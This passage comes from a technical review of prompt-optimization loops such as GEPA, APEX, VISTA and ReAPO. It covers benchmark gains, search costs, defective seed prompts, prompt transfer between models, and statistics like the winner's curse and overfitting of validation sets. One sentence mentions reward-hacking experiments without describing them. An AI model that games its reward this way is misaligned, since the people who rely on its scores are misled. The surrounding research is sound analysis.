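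GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini is more than a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second query should look for the missing documents, not paraphrase the question. In one of its examples, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

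Prompts like this are still up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, which include worked examples. But they may be longer than necessary. *ESPO* (2026) introduces a similar loop that favours prompts whose validation scores stay high when the program resamples the tasks. On HotpotQA, its prompt achieved comparable accuracy with 1,008 characters, compared with 2,845 for GEPA's.

### Which examples should the optimizer see?

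GEPA shows the optimizer every example in a random batch, whether it succeeded or failed. Zhou and Cheng tested nine variations of a similar loop, including the failures-only and no-examples versions compared in the previous section. Unlike GEPA, their loop writes five rewrites per round and sends only the best one to validation.

Showing the optimizer a roughly even mix of failures and successes gained 7.5 points on average, slightly less than the 8.0 from failures alone, but the mix ranked higher across the five sets of tasks. A random mix, the closest to GEPA's own practice, gained only 3.6 points. An optimizer that saw no examples gained more, 4.5 points, when the loop tested its rewrites on a few tasks before validation, but only 1.4 without that test. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing the rewrites, which fits Melcer and colleagues' view that loops mostly add general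 advice.

Zhou and Cheng also had a model choose the best of the five rewrites by reading them instead of measuring their scores. The average gain fell to 2.2 points, and on three of the five sets the loop ended with the seed prompt. Telling the optimizer to write down facts from the examples, as GEPA does, worked better than forbidding it on HotpotQA but slightly worse on olympiad maths.

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes choosing the successes more carefully. The program finds a group of similar tasks with many errors and shows the optimizer both failures and successes from that group. For the shop, these might be emails that mention both goods and money, some sorted into the right folder and some into the wrong one. The optimizer can then look for the rule that separates the successes from the failures. Zhou and Cheng's even mix doesn't test this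 idea, because they drew the successes at random.

### When the seed prompt is the problem

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found a case in which GEPA made a bad prompt worse. They used the seed prompt that GEPA's developers supply for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It tells the executor to fill in two fields, first the final answer and then the step-by-step solution. A language model writes its output in order, so the executor has to give its answer before it works through the problem.

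With this seed, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 23.81% of the test problems. After GEPA rewrote the prompt, the model solved 13.50%. Swapping the two fields by hand raised the score to 85.59%. GEPA's rewrites added advice on percentages, round trips and checking sums, but all of them kept the fields in the wrong order. A wrong answer looks like an arithmetic mistake and gives no sign that the order of the fields is the problem.

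The damage did not show in the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose among candidates. In the search that Liu and colleagues show in detail, the best validation score rose from 26% to 38%. The validation set had only 50 problems, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap between validation and test scores. The cause is unclear. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen3-8B as the optimizer, GEPA finished at 23.43%, about where it had started. So the loop doesn't always do damage with this seed, but neither optimizer found the fault.

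Liu and colleagues' remedy, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model suggests three possible causes of the failures, mostly from a list of common prompt defects. Another model rewrites the prompt separately for each cause. The program tests all three rewrites on the same batch, then validates the one that helps most. It records the cause and the gain so people can later see why the loop made each change. In about one round in five, VISTA starts again from a blank prompt to escape any faults in the seed prompt.

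VISTA reached 87.57% accuracy from the defective seed, close to the 87.34% it scored when the fields were in the right order from the start. GEPA scored 86.53% with the right order. But Liu and colleagues wrote the list of defects by hand, and its first entry describes this problem. Without the list, VISTA's accuracy from the defective seed was 22.97%, so the experiment shows that a loop can fix a defect that somebody has already thought of.

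A strong executor can hide such a defect. Liu and colleagues also ran GEPA with the larger GPT-4.1 mini as the executor and gave the resulting prompt to Qwen3-4B, which scored 22.74%. A company that switches to a cheaper model could run into the same problem.

Other evidence on bad seeds is mixed. *ESPO* reports that GEPA recovered well from deliberately misleading seeds on seven sets of tasks, raising the average score from 31.12% to 70.91%. Those seeds may have been easier to repair: one told the executor to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, which produces a visible pattern of errors. In *MAGE* (2026), however, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on hard maths problems, against 62.4% for the seed. GEPA always keeps the seed in its pool, so it can only end up with a worse prompt if the validation scores rank the candidates wrongly.

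### Which tasks are worth testing on?

APEX, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the budget on the tasks that best distinguish one prompt from another. It classifies a task as easy if the last five prompts to attempt it all succeeded, hard if they all failed, and mixed otherwise. Running a new prompt on an easy task usually reveals nothing, because almost any prompt will pass.

APEX keeps a single current prompt. Each round, the optimizer reads five failures, preferably from mixed tasks, which a recent prompt has solved. The program then compares the old and new prompts on 100 tasks, again favoring mixed ones. Some of these are tasks the old prompt already solves, included to catch rewrites that break something, and their share grows as the prompt improves.

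With a budget of 5,000 evaluations, APEX raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on three benchmarks by 11.2 points, compared with 5.2 for GEPA and 4.3 for ProTeGi. GEPA was at a disadvantage because it ran every accepted candidate on the full set of 500 to 700 tasks, so the budget covered at most ten validations. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested using smaller or changing validation sets.

Wang and colleagues' tests on IFBench give better evidence that the choice of tasks matters. APEX scored 52.3%, while the same loop with randomly chosen tasks scored 42.9%. With only hard tasks, the loop scored 30.3%, below the initial prompt's 38.5%. Failures that no prompt can fix apparently lead the optimizer to add instructions that hurt performance.

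Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why some sets of tasks give a loop so little to work with. Suppose the program tries *N* prompts on one task, with *M* runs each, and prompt *n* has a true success rate of *p*ₙ. The measured scores will differ from prompt to prompt, and their expected variance is:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{C}{M}+D$$

Here *C* is the average of *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ) over the prompts, and *D* is the variance of their true success rates. The first term is due to chance and shrinks with more runs, while the second reflects real differences between the prompts. A loop can make progress only if those differences are large enough to detect despite the chance variation. They were larger than the chance term on IFBench and smaller on AIME, an American maths competition for school students. APEX doesn't separate real differences from chance. If an executor solves a task half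 the time whatever the prompt, five runs will still give a mixed result 94% of the time.

Adding tasks can hide differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 40%, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 points on each problem, but both average 60% across the two. Gao and colleagues found this effect on AIME, where different problems favoured different prompts.

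The p1 method keeps only the few tasks, usually two, that show real differences between prompts. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, while the weights of the model that follows those prompts stay fixed. With two problems from the 2024 competition, p1 raised a small Qwen3 model's score on the 2025 competition from 47.03% to 54.01%. The score was 46.87% with GEPA and 47.24% with reinforcement learning on all 30 problems. Giving GEPA the same two problems for training or validation didn't help, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain p1's higher score.

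The winning prompt told the executor to write out its thoughts in full, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt instead contained geometry facts that seem to come from a particular training problem. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA memorises its examples. This is unsurprising, since GEPA's instructions are to record specialised facts.

Training on so few tasks is risky. p1 scored 47.81% after training on one single problem and 44.95% after training on another, which was worse than using no prompt. Training on another pair of problems gave 50.10%, and for a still smaller model the best pair added only about one point. On IFBench, where a prompt that helps with one task tends to help with the others, p1 did worse the fewer tasks it used. It scored 37.41% with 16 of the 64 training tasks, while GEPA scored 39.12% with all 64.

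## How much do the loops improve results?

Prompt-rewriting loops add from nothing to about 30 percentage points to the seed prompt's score, and occasionally lower it. The usual reference point is the six-benchmark test that Agrawal and colleagues ran when they introduced GEPA. Other researchers have since repeated much of that test and found that the gains vary widely with the model and the seed prompt.

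### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using Qwen3 8B as the executor. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The weight updates were low-rank, meaning that training keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and learns two much thinner matrices whose product is added to *W*. The comparison covered the four benchmarks from the previous section, AIME-2025, and LiveBench-Math, a set of maths questions chosen so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

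| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
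| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

On average, GEPA scored 9.6 points above the seed and 5.9 above GRPO. Nearly all of its lead over GRPO came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the program searches Wikipedia. GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, but that is only about two of the test's 30 problems. MIPROv2 fell below the seed on three benchmarks, including AIME-2025. Merging lowered GEPA's IFBench score by ten points, leaving it well below the seed. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the merges were badly timed, but *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) points out that they never varied the timing or number of merges.

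GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA used 3,936 on average, about a sixth as many. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts.

GRPO may have had too little training. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues mention other projects that used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They did try updating all the weights, but the result was similar. GEPA also had more information to learn from, since its optimizer read traces and written comments while GRPO received only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists richer feedback among the reasons such comparisons can't settle whether it is better to change prompts or weights.

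### When does weight training still win?

The AIME-2025 result is weak evidence for weight training, partly because the test is small. The p1 method described in the previous section also later found a prompt that raised another small Qwen3 model's score on the same competition by seven points, so GEPA's shortfall may reflect a poor search rather than a limit on what prompts can do.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a study of a simpler prompt search, in which GRPO did better on some tasks. GEPA also often scored below reinforcement learning in Biddulph and Carroll's reward-hacking experiments, which a later section covers.

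Reinforcement learning and prompt optimization can also be combined. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested combinations on 221 difficult HoVer problems. Reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4% accuracy. Running GEPA on the trained model raised that to 19.3%, and alternating between the two throughout training gave 21.2%. The prompt and the weights had adapted to each other, since accuracy fell to 17.9% when the researchers gave the jointly trained model a prompt optimized for the original model. The differences are a few points on one benchmark, but they suggest that a team able to train the weights should still optimize the prompt, and do so again after training.

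### Do other researchers get the same gains?

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 Mini but left out GRPO. The average score rose from 53.03 with the seed prompt to 58.67 with MIPROv2, 59.14 with TextGrad, 65.22 with GEPA and 66.36 with GEPA plus merging. GEPA raised the HotpotQA score from 38 to 69, which accounted for more than two fifths of its total gain.

Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, ran each of the published GPT-4.1 Mini prompts five times on the test tasks. They work for UiPath, a company that sells agent software, and were promoting a rival loop called ReAPO. The gain on HotpotQA remained large. On IFBench, GEPA's gain shrank from 4.9 points to 2.4, and MIPROv2 scored slightly higher. GEPA's AIME-2025 prompt had originally scored 59.3%, but in the new runs it scored below ReAPO's 50.7%, while the seed prompt scored 46.7%. Much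 of the original ten-point gain on AIME was therefore probably luck (see the next section).

A more demanding check is to repeat the whole search. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026), in *FAPO*, ran the search three times for each benchmark with three executors, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer. Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran GEPA on four of the benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how many points GEPA added to the seed's score in each case.

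| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, original | GPT-4.1 Mini, rerun | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +31.0 | +30.5 | +0.7 | +5.1 | +9.5 |
| HoVer | +5.3 | +15.8 | +5.5 | +29.1 | +20.4 |
| IFBench | +4.9 | +29.0 | +23.9 | +7.8 | – |
| PUPA | +15.9 | +22.3 | +1.0 | +25.5 | – |
| AIME-2025 | +10.0 | +1.6 | +8.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | +5.9 | +11.5 | +25.5 | +7.9 | +7.4 |

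GEPA's prompts beat the seed prompt in all 18 of Kassianik and colleagues' comparisons, by 14 points on average. This is good evidence that the method works for researchers other than its inventors. The size of a gain is harder to interpret, because it depends on how poorly the seed prompt scores. On IFBench, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 47.8% to 52.7% in the original study and from 25.7% to 54.8% in the rerun. The final scores are about the same, but the gain was 5 points in the original study and 29 in the rerun.

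Some tests found no gain. Krazius and colleagues tested a much simpler loop than GEPA, using GPT-4o-mini and 200 test questions from each of six benchmarks. The unoptimized prompts averaged 74.5%. After three rounds of rewriting, the averages were between 74.0% and 74.3%, whether the loop had 100, 200 or 300 examples to work with. When the program instead looked up the five most similar of the 300 examples and added them to each question, the average was 78.3%. That advantage is uncertain too, because Krazius and colleagues tested for significance only between the top methods on each benchmark and found no significant differences.

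### Which tasks gain most?

The largest gains tend to come when the seed prompt omits a requirement of the scoring. HotpotQA, for example, requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a full sentence containing the right name counts as wrong. When Kassianik and colleagues ran their own loop with GPT-4.1 Mini, an early rewrite added an instruction to keep answers short, and the validation score rose from 39.2% to 65.7%. The next rewrite added an instruction to always give an answer, and the score rose to 70.3%. Together, these two rules about the form of the answer produced a gain as large as GEPA's. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 gained much less. They scored about 56% with the seed prompt, perhaps because their answers were already shorter.

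*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from GEPA on an easier version of HotpotQA. The models received ten paragraphs with each question, so they didn't have to search, and the score gave partial credit for overlapping words. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, two open models that reason before answering, scored about 82% with a one-line prompt. GEPA's prompt made no significant difference for DeepSeek, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the prompt it started from. A carefully handwritten prompt lowered both models' scores by more than two points.

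On 250 competition maths problems, however, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. The prompt for DeepSeek specified exact values instead of decimals and a format for multiple-choice answers, and much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving answers in the form the checker required. Qwen solved 22 problems only with GEPA's prompt and 3 only with the seed prompt. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from better maths.

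A good starting prompt can leave less room for improvement, but it doesn't always. In a pilot study by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor a second optimizer improved on the hand-tuned prompt they started from. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a dialogue-tracking task on which GEPA added another 3.2 points to a prompt that earlier GEPA searches had produced.

Prompt rewriting can help a lot with business tasks because they depend on rules and tools that are new to a general-purpose model. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested five such tasks, using GPT-5 both to perform the tasks and to rewrite the prompts. GEPA raised the score on insurance claims from 57.3% to 90.3% and on scheduling meetings from 44.0% to 70.0%. On routing customer enquiries, neither GEPA nor ReAPO beat the original prompt. On product questions, GEPA's prompt lowered the score from 83.7% to 73.3%, mainly because the agent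 often failed to submit an answer. When the researchers forced the agent to submit an answer in every run, GEPA's prompt scored 85.2%, against 84.4% for the original.

Seeing failures also seems to matter more to the optimizer on these unfamiliar tasks than on public benchmarks. Dumitrescu and colleagues showed GPT-5, the optimizer, only the overall score of each prompt, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the executor. On HotpotQA, a public benchmark, GPT-5 wrote a prompt that scored 66.8%, compared with 68.2% when it had full information. On scheduling meetings, its prompt scored 36.1%, below both the original prompt's 51.4% and the 71.1% it reached with full information. They think GPT-5 already knew what the public benchmarks require. If so, results on public benchmarks may overstate what a loop can learn about a company's own work.

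### Do the gains persist with stronger models?

The strongest executor in these comparisons is Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it on three agent benchmarks, where the model carries out many steps with software tools. GAIA2 simulates a personal assistant on a smartphone, SWE-Bench Pro involves changing large software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 involves working at the command line. The researchers compared GEPA, which changed only the prompts, with their own method, AutoSaddler, which could change the whole harness.

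| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | GEPA | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 300 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 237 | 37.3% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 40 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

GEPA's gains of 1.6, 5.2 and 2.5 points are small, and the last is one task out of 40. The test was stricter than most because the training and test tasks came from different groups. For SWE-Bench Pro, the loops learned from one software project, chose candidates using two others, and were tested on three more, so rules specific to one project would not have helped. Each method also ran only one search per benchmark, and when Park and colleagues repeated AutoSaddler's search on GAIA2, its score was 58.6% instead of 62.0%.

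A strong model can still benefit from a prompt that supplies a convention the model lacks. Kassianik and colleagues had GPT-5 match descriptions of security flaws to 263 standard categories. Their loop, restricted to prompt edits for this task, added rules about how the US vulnerability database uses easily confused categories. Accuracy on 827 test cases rose from 72.1% to 76.1%. By contrast, *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) reports that GEPA produced no improvement on a maths benchmark where the seed already scored close to the maximum.

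The improvement therefore seems to depend less on the model's strength than on what the prompt can still add. Stronger models need less advice on how to reason or present an answer, but the prompt still has to supply a firm's private rules. Confirming this would require direct evidence on the newest models.

A better prompt also doesn't necessarily let a cheap model replace an expensive one. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used to detect faulty citations. The new prompt helped, but Haiku still did not match larger models using the standard prompt.

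### Changing the rest of the program

AutoSaddler's larger gains came partly from changes to code. A coding agent reads records of failed runs and the harness's source code, then changes a prompt, a tool or the control logic. As in GEPA, the change must improve results on a small batch before the program tests it on separate validation tasks. When Park and colleagues removed the rules that steered the agent towards different kinds of change, 91.5% of its edits were to text and the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. Code changes fixed about as many failures as text changes (55% against 58%) but broke fewer tasks that had worked before (8% against 17%).

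Removing the validation tasks and the agent's review of each change lowered the score even more, to 50.6%, below the original harness's score.

Kassianik and colleagues' loop, FAPO, also has a coding agent but tries prompt edits first. It beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. Most of that lead came from HoVer and IFBench, where FAPO changed the program. For HoVer, it added more rounds of searching. For IFBench, it added ordinary code that makes the output satisfy the instructions, so the gain there is weak evidence about prompts. On the other four benchmarks, FAPO changed only prompts, and its average lead was about four points. GEPA did slightly better on AIME with all three models, but those differences could be due to chance.

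Program changes also made the results less predictable. On IFBench with Gemma 3, FAPO averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points across three searches. Some searches found a useful change to the program and others did not.

### Does a prompt work with another model?

Prompts optimized for one model can also improve another model's results, which is useful to a company that changes models. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The average score was 62.03, nine points higher than with the seed prompts and three lower than with the prompts GEPA had written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the gain came from HotpotQA, and the gains on IFBench and LiveBench-Math were only one or two points.

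Dumitrescu and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from GPT-4.1 Mini to the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On HoVer, GEPA's transferred prompt raised the score from 36.9% to 49.9%. A prompt written for Qwen3.5-9B reached 57.3%, so the transferred prompt achieved about two thirds of that gain.

An average score can hide a more important change in behaviour. The PUPA score is the average of two measures, answer quality and privacy. With GEPA's prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini withheld 93.9% of the private information and Qwen3.5-9B withheld 86.9%, so the leaks roughly doubled even though answer quality rose slightly. With ReAPO's prompt, which stated the privacy rule separately from the quality instructions, the same switch of model raised the share withheld from 88.9% to 96.1%. Neither change was predictable from GPT-4.1 Mini's scores.

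*Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts did not transfer reliably between models. Handwritten prompts beat them on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on algebra with GLM 5. Judging by the scores, each benchmark had only about 36 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, retesting a prompt after changing models is worthwhile because it takes little compute compared with a new search.

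### What does a search cost?

Writing a candidate takes one request to the optimizer, but scoring it means running the whole program on many tasks. An accepted rewrite on HotpotQA uses 306 rollouts, nearly all for validation. The program calls the executor four times per rollout, for a total of 1,224 requests.

The validation set has to be large because a score on a few tasks is imprecise. If a prompt succeeds on a proportion *p* of all possible tasks, the standard error of its score on *n* randomly chosen tasks is:

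$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a prompt that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 2.9 percentage points with 300 tasks and 5.8 with 75. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, but writing the candidate prompt takes no more work. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts and used most of its budget for validation.

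In money, these searches are fairly cheap. Dumitrescu and colleagues calculated the cost of GEPA's six original searches with GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, at October 2026 prices:

| Benchmark | GEPA rollouts | GEPA tokens | GEPA cost | ReAPO rollouts | ReAPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,871 | 24.7 million | $13.90 | 900 | $2.30 |
| HoVer | 7,051 | 25.9 million | $16.20 | 900 | $3.90 |
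| AIME-2025 | 1,839 | 14.4 million | $17.70 | 270 | $2.60 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 5.3 million | $5.20 | 726 | $3.00 |
| IFBench | 3,593 | 7.6 million | $5.70 | 1,050 | $2.50 |
| PUPA | 2,426 | 8.3 million | $5.80 | 666 | $3.10 |
| Total | 23,619 | 86.3 million | $64.50 | 4,512 | $17.40 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. Providers charge by the token, so the number of rollouts doesn't reliably predict what a search costs. The AIME search had about a quarter as many rollouts as the HotpotQA search but cost more, because maths solutions are long and GPT-4.1 Mini's output costs four times as much per token as its input.

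ReAPO needs less compute because it has no validation set. A single agent rewrites one prompt over five or six rounds, runs each version on all the training tasks, and keeps the version with the best training score. This lets the agent study the failures from every rollout. With GPT-4.1 Mini, ReAPO's prompts did about as well as GEPA's on five of the six benchmarks and slightly worse on PUPA. On the insurance claims task, an early rewrite included an instruction to return the answer as plain text instead of submitting it through the required tool. Because ReAPO follows a single prompt, every later version inherited the mistake, and ReAPO scored 80.2%. GEPA, which can go back to another candidate in its pool, scored 90.3%.

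Stopping GEPA early to save money can leave the prompt unchanged. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that 15 of 21 GEPA searches (71%) returned the original five-word prompt when limited to 250 calls, compared with 5% at 1,000 calls.

The finished prompt also affects the cost and speed of every later request. In Giummarra and colleagues' maths test with Qwen, GEPA's prompt increased the input from about 163 tokens to 1,414 and the total tokens per response by 63%. But the model wrote about 380 fewer tokens per answer. If each output token costs four times as much as an input token, as with GPT-4.1 Mini, the longer prompt would make each request slightly cheaper. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek wrote more with GEPA's prompt than with the seed prompt and took 43% longer to respond, with no gain in accuracy.

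None of these figures includes the work of preparing the tasks. The HotpotQA search used 150 training tasks and 300 validation tasks, all with reference answers. If the furniture shop's staff took one minute to label each email, 450 emails would take seven and a half hours, and their wages would be far more than the $13.90 for the search.

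## How much of a measured gain is luck?

A prompt's score depends partly on which tasks are in the sample, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring prompt tends to keep one whose score was lucky. The winning prompt's validation score therefore usually overstates how well it will do on new tasks. The overstatement can be larger than the real improvement with 16 validation tasks, but it usually falls to a few points with a few hundred.

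### The winner's curse

Suppose a loop produces 50 candidates that are all equally good, each able to solve 70% of all possible tasks. The loop scores each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore:

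$$70\% + 2.25\times 4.6\% \approx 80\%$$

The loop appears to have gained ten points, but the winner is no better than the others and would score about 70% on new tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The winner's measured score would be about 77% with ten candidates, and about 73% with 50 candidates and 1,000 tasks. The winner's curse also affects people who try several prompts by hand and report the best score on the same examples, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns.

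This calculation assumes the candidates' errors are independent, but in practice a loop runs all its candidates on the same validation tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't help any one candidate win. If half the variance in the scores is shared this way, the winner's excess falls from ten points to about seven.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit:

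$$\text{true lead}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

Both leads are relative to the average candidate in the same round. The spread of the candidates' true accuracies is *s*, and the spread of the measurement errors that differ between candidates is *e*. If *s* and *e* are equal, half of the measured lead is real.

Hu and Tang checked how much of a measured gain is luck in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four candidates at a time. They also scored every candidate on 600 tasks the loops never used. When they chose winners by their scores on 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the model and the task.

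Luck matters more once the easy improvements are gone. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the prompt they revised. When most changes make a prompt worse, many of those that seem to help actually made it worse and scored well by luck.

### How many tasks does it take to detect a gain?

The loop doesn't use the test set to choose prompts, so test scores avoid the winner's curse, but they still have a standard error. Agrawal and colleagues ran each of the 30 AIME-2025 problems five times. Over 150 runs, randomness in the model's answers can give a score a standard error of up to 4 points, and the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 6. GPT-4.1 Mini's ten-point gain was therefore less than two standard errors, so it is unsurprising that most of it disappeared when Dumitrescu and colleagues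 ran the prompts again.

Suppose a rewrite really does raise accuracy from 70% to 75%, and each prompt runs on its own random sample of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each prompt needs this many tasks:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take only about 290 tasks per prompt. Most of the test sets in the previous section have 300 tasks or fewer.

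### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Running both prompts on the same tasks usually gives a more precise comparison. A task that both prompts solve, or both fail, doesn't help to show which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Let *q* be the share of tasks that exactly one prompt solves, and Δ the difference in accuracy. The number of tasks needed is then:

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

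If the new prompt corrects 10% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, *q* is 0.15 and Δ is 0.05, which gives about 460 tasks instead of 1,250. If success with one prompt were independent of success with the other, their results would differ on 40% of the tasks, and the formula would give 1,250 again.

In the furniture shop, the seed prompt sorted 35 of the 50 test emails correctly and the final prompt sorted 41. If the final prompt corrected six emails and spoiled none, the result is fairly convincing, because six coin flips all land the same way only about 3% of the time. If it corrected nine and spoiled three, the evidence is weaker, because twelve coin flips split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The two scores alone don't show which of these happened.

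Giummarra and colleagues used a test of this kind, randomly reversing the sign of each task's difference 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a total at least as large as the real one. Coin flips would give a split as uneven as the 22 to 3 in their maths experiment with Qwen only about once in 6,000 tries. This reasoning requires that the two prompts were chosen beforehand, so it doesn't apply to a winning prompt's results on the same validation tasks used to select it.

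### Why does a validation set wear out?

Researchers can correct for testing many candidates if they have the full list before they start. A prompt-rewriting loop has no such list, because earlier scores determine which prompts it builds on. Over many rounds, the selected prompt can come to fit the peculiarities of the validation tasks, even if the optimizer never reads those tasks.

Hu and Tang measured how far the current prompt's score on the reused tasks exceeded its accuracy on the 600 new ones, then subtracted the same difference for the seed prompt. With 16 reused tasks, the excess averaged 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256, the averages were 0.0 and 1.7 points. Judge models can have the same problem. The next section describes one that reached 80% agreement on the subset used for tuning but 51.9% on the full set.

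In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed limiting how much information each check gives about the reserved data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the reserved data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the reserved-data result with random noise added. The number of checks it can support grows exponentially with the size of the reserved set, as long as few of the results overfit.

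A second method gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether accuracy is above 75%. After *k* answers, at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers are possible, so the chance of being misled is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a single check on fresh data. GEPA takes far more information from its validation set, because it uses every candidate's score on every task to choose parents.

Drawing new validation tasks each round did worse than reusing the same set in the one case that Hu and Tang tried. The loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16 over three runs, and its average gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. A possible reason is that a prompt with a lucky score on a reused set is hard to beat, which keeps out harmful rewrites as well as some good ones. With new tasks, every rewrite has another chance of a lucky score. Stricter acceptance tests did not improve whole runs either, though a later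 section discusses tests that use a statistical lower bound.

### Do prompts overfit less than weights?

There is an argument that prompts should suffer less from overfitting than weights do. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, whereas there are far fewer short, natural sentences to choose from, and so fewer chances for one to fit by luck. A generalization bound turns this into a guarantee. If the loop chooses from a fixed list of *N* prompts and scores them on *n* random tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt on the list satisfies:

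$$\text{true error}\le\text{measured error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the 50 candidates and 100 tasks above, with δ at 0.05, the last term is 19 points, so the winner's true accuracy is at least 61%. But a loop can write any prompt, so *N* has to count every prompt it might have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the term is 75 points for prompts of ten tokens. For prompts of 400 tokens it is 465 points, so the bound guarantees nothing about the winner's accuracy.

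In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) obtained a tighter bound by favouring natural sentences. They replaced ln *N* with ln(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability a language model gives the prompt. They tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with a short text for each class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bound put the error at no more than 31.9%, and the measured test error was 25.6%. Their prompt search also failed to fit randomly changed labels, which neural networks can memorise.

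Prompts lost their advantage over weights when there was little data. Using 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the search found prompts with an error of 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on the test images. A single layer of weights trained on the same number of images had errors of 0% and 3.8%. The weights generalised better, although the bound for them was useless.

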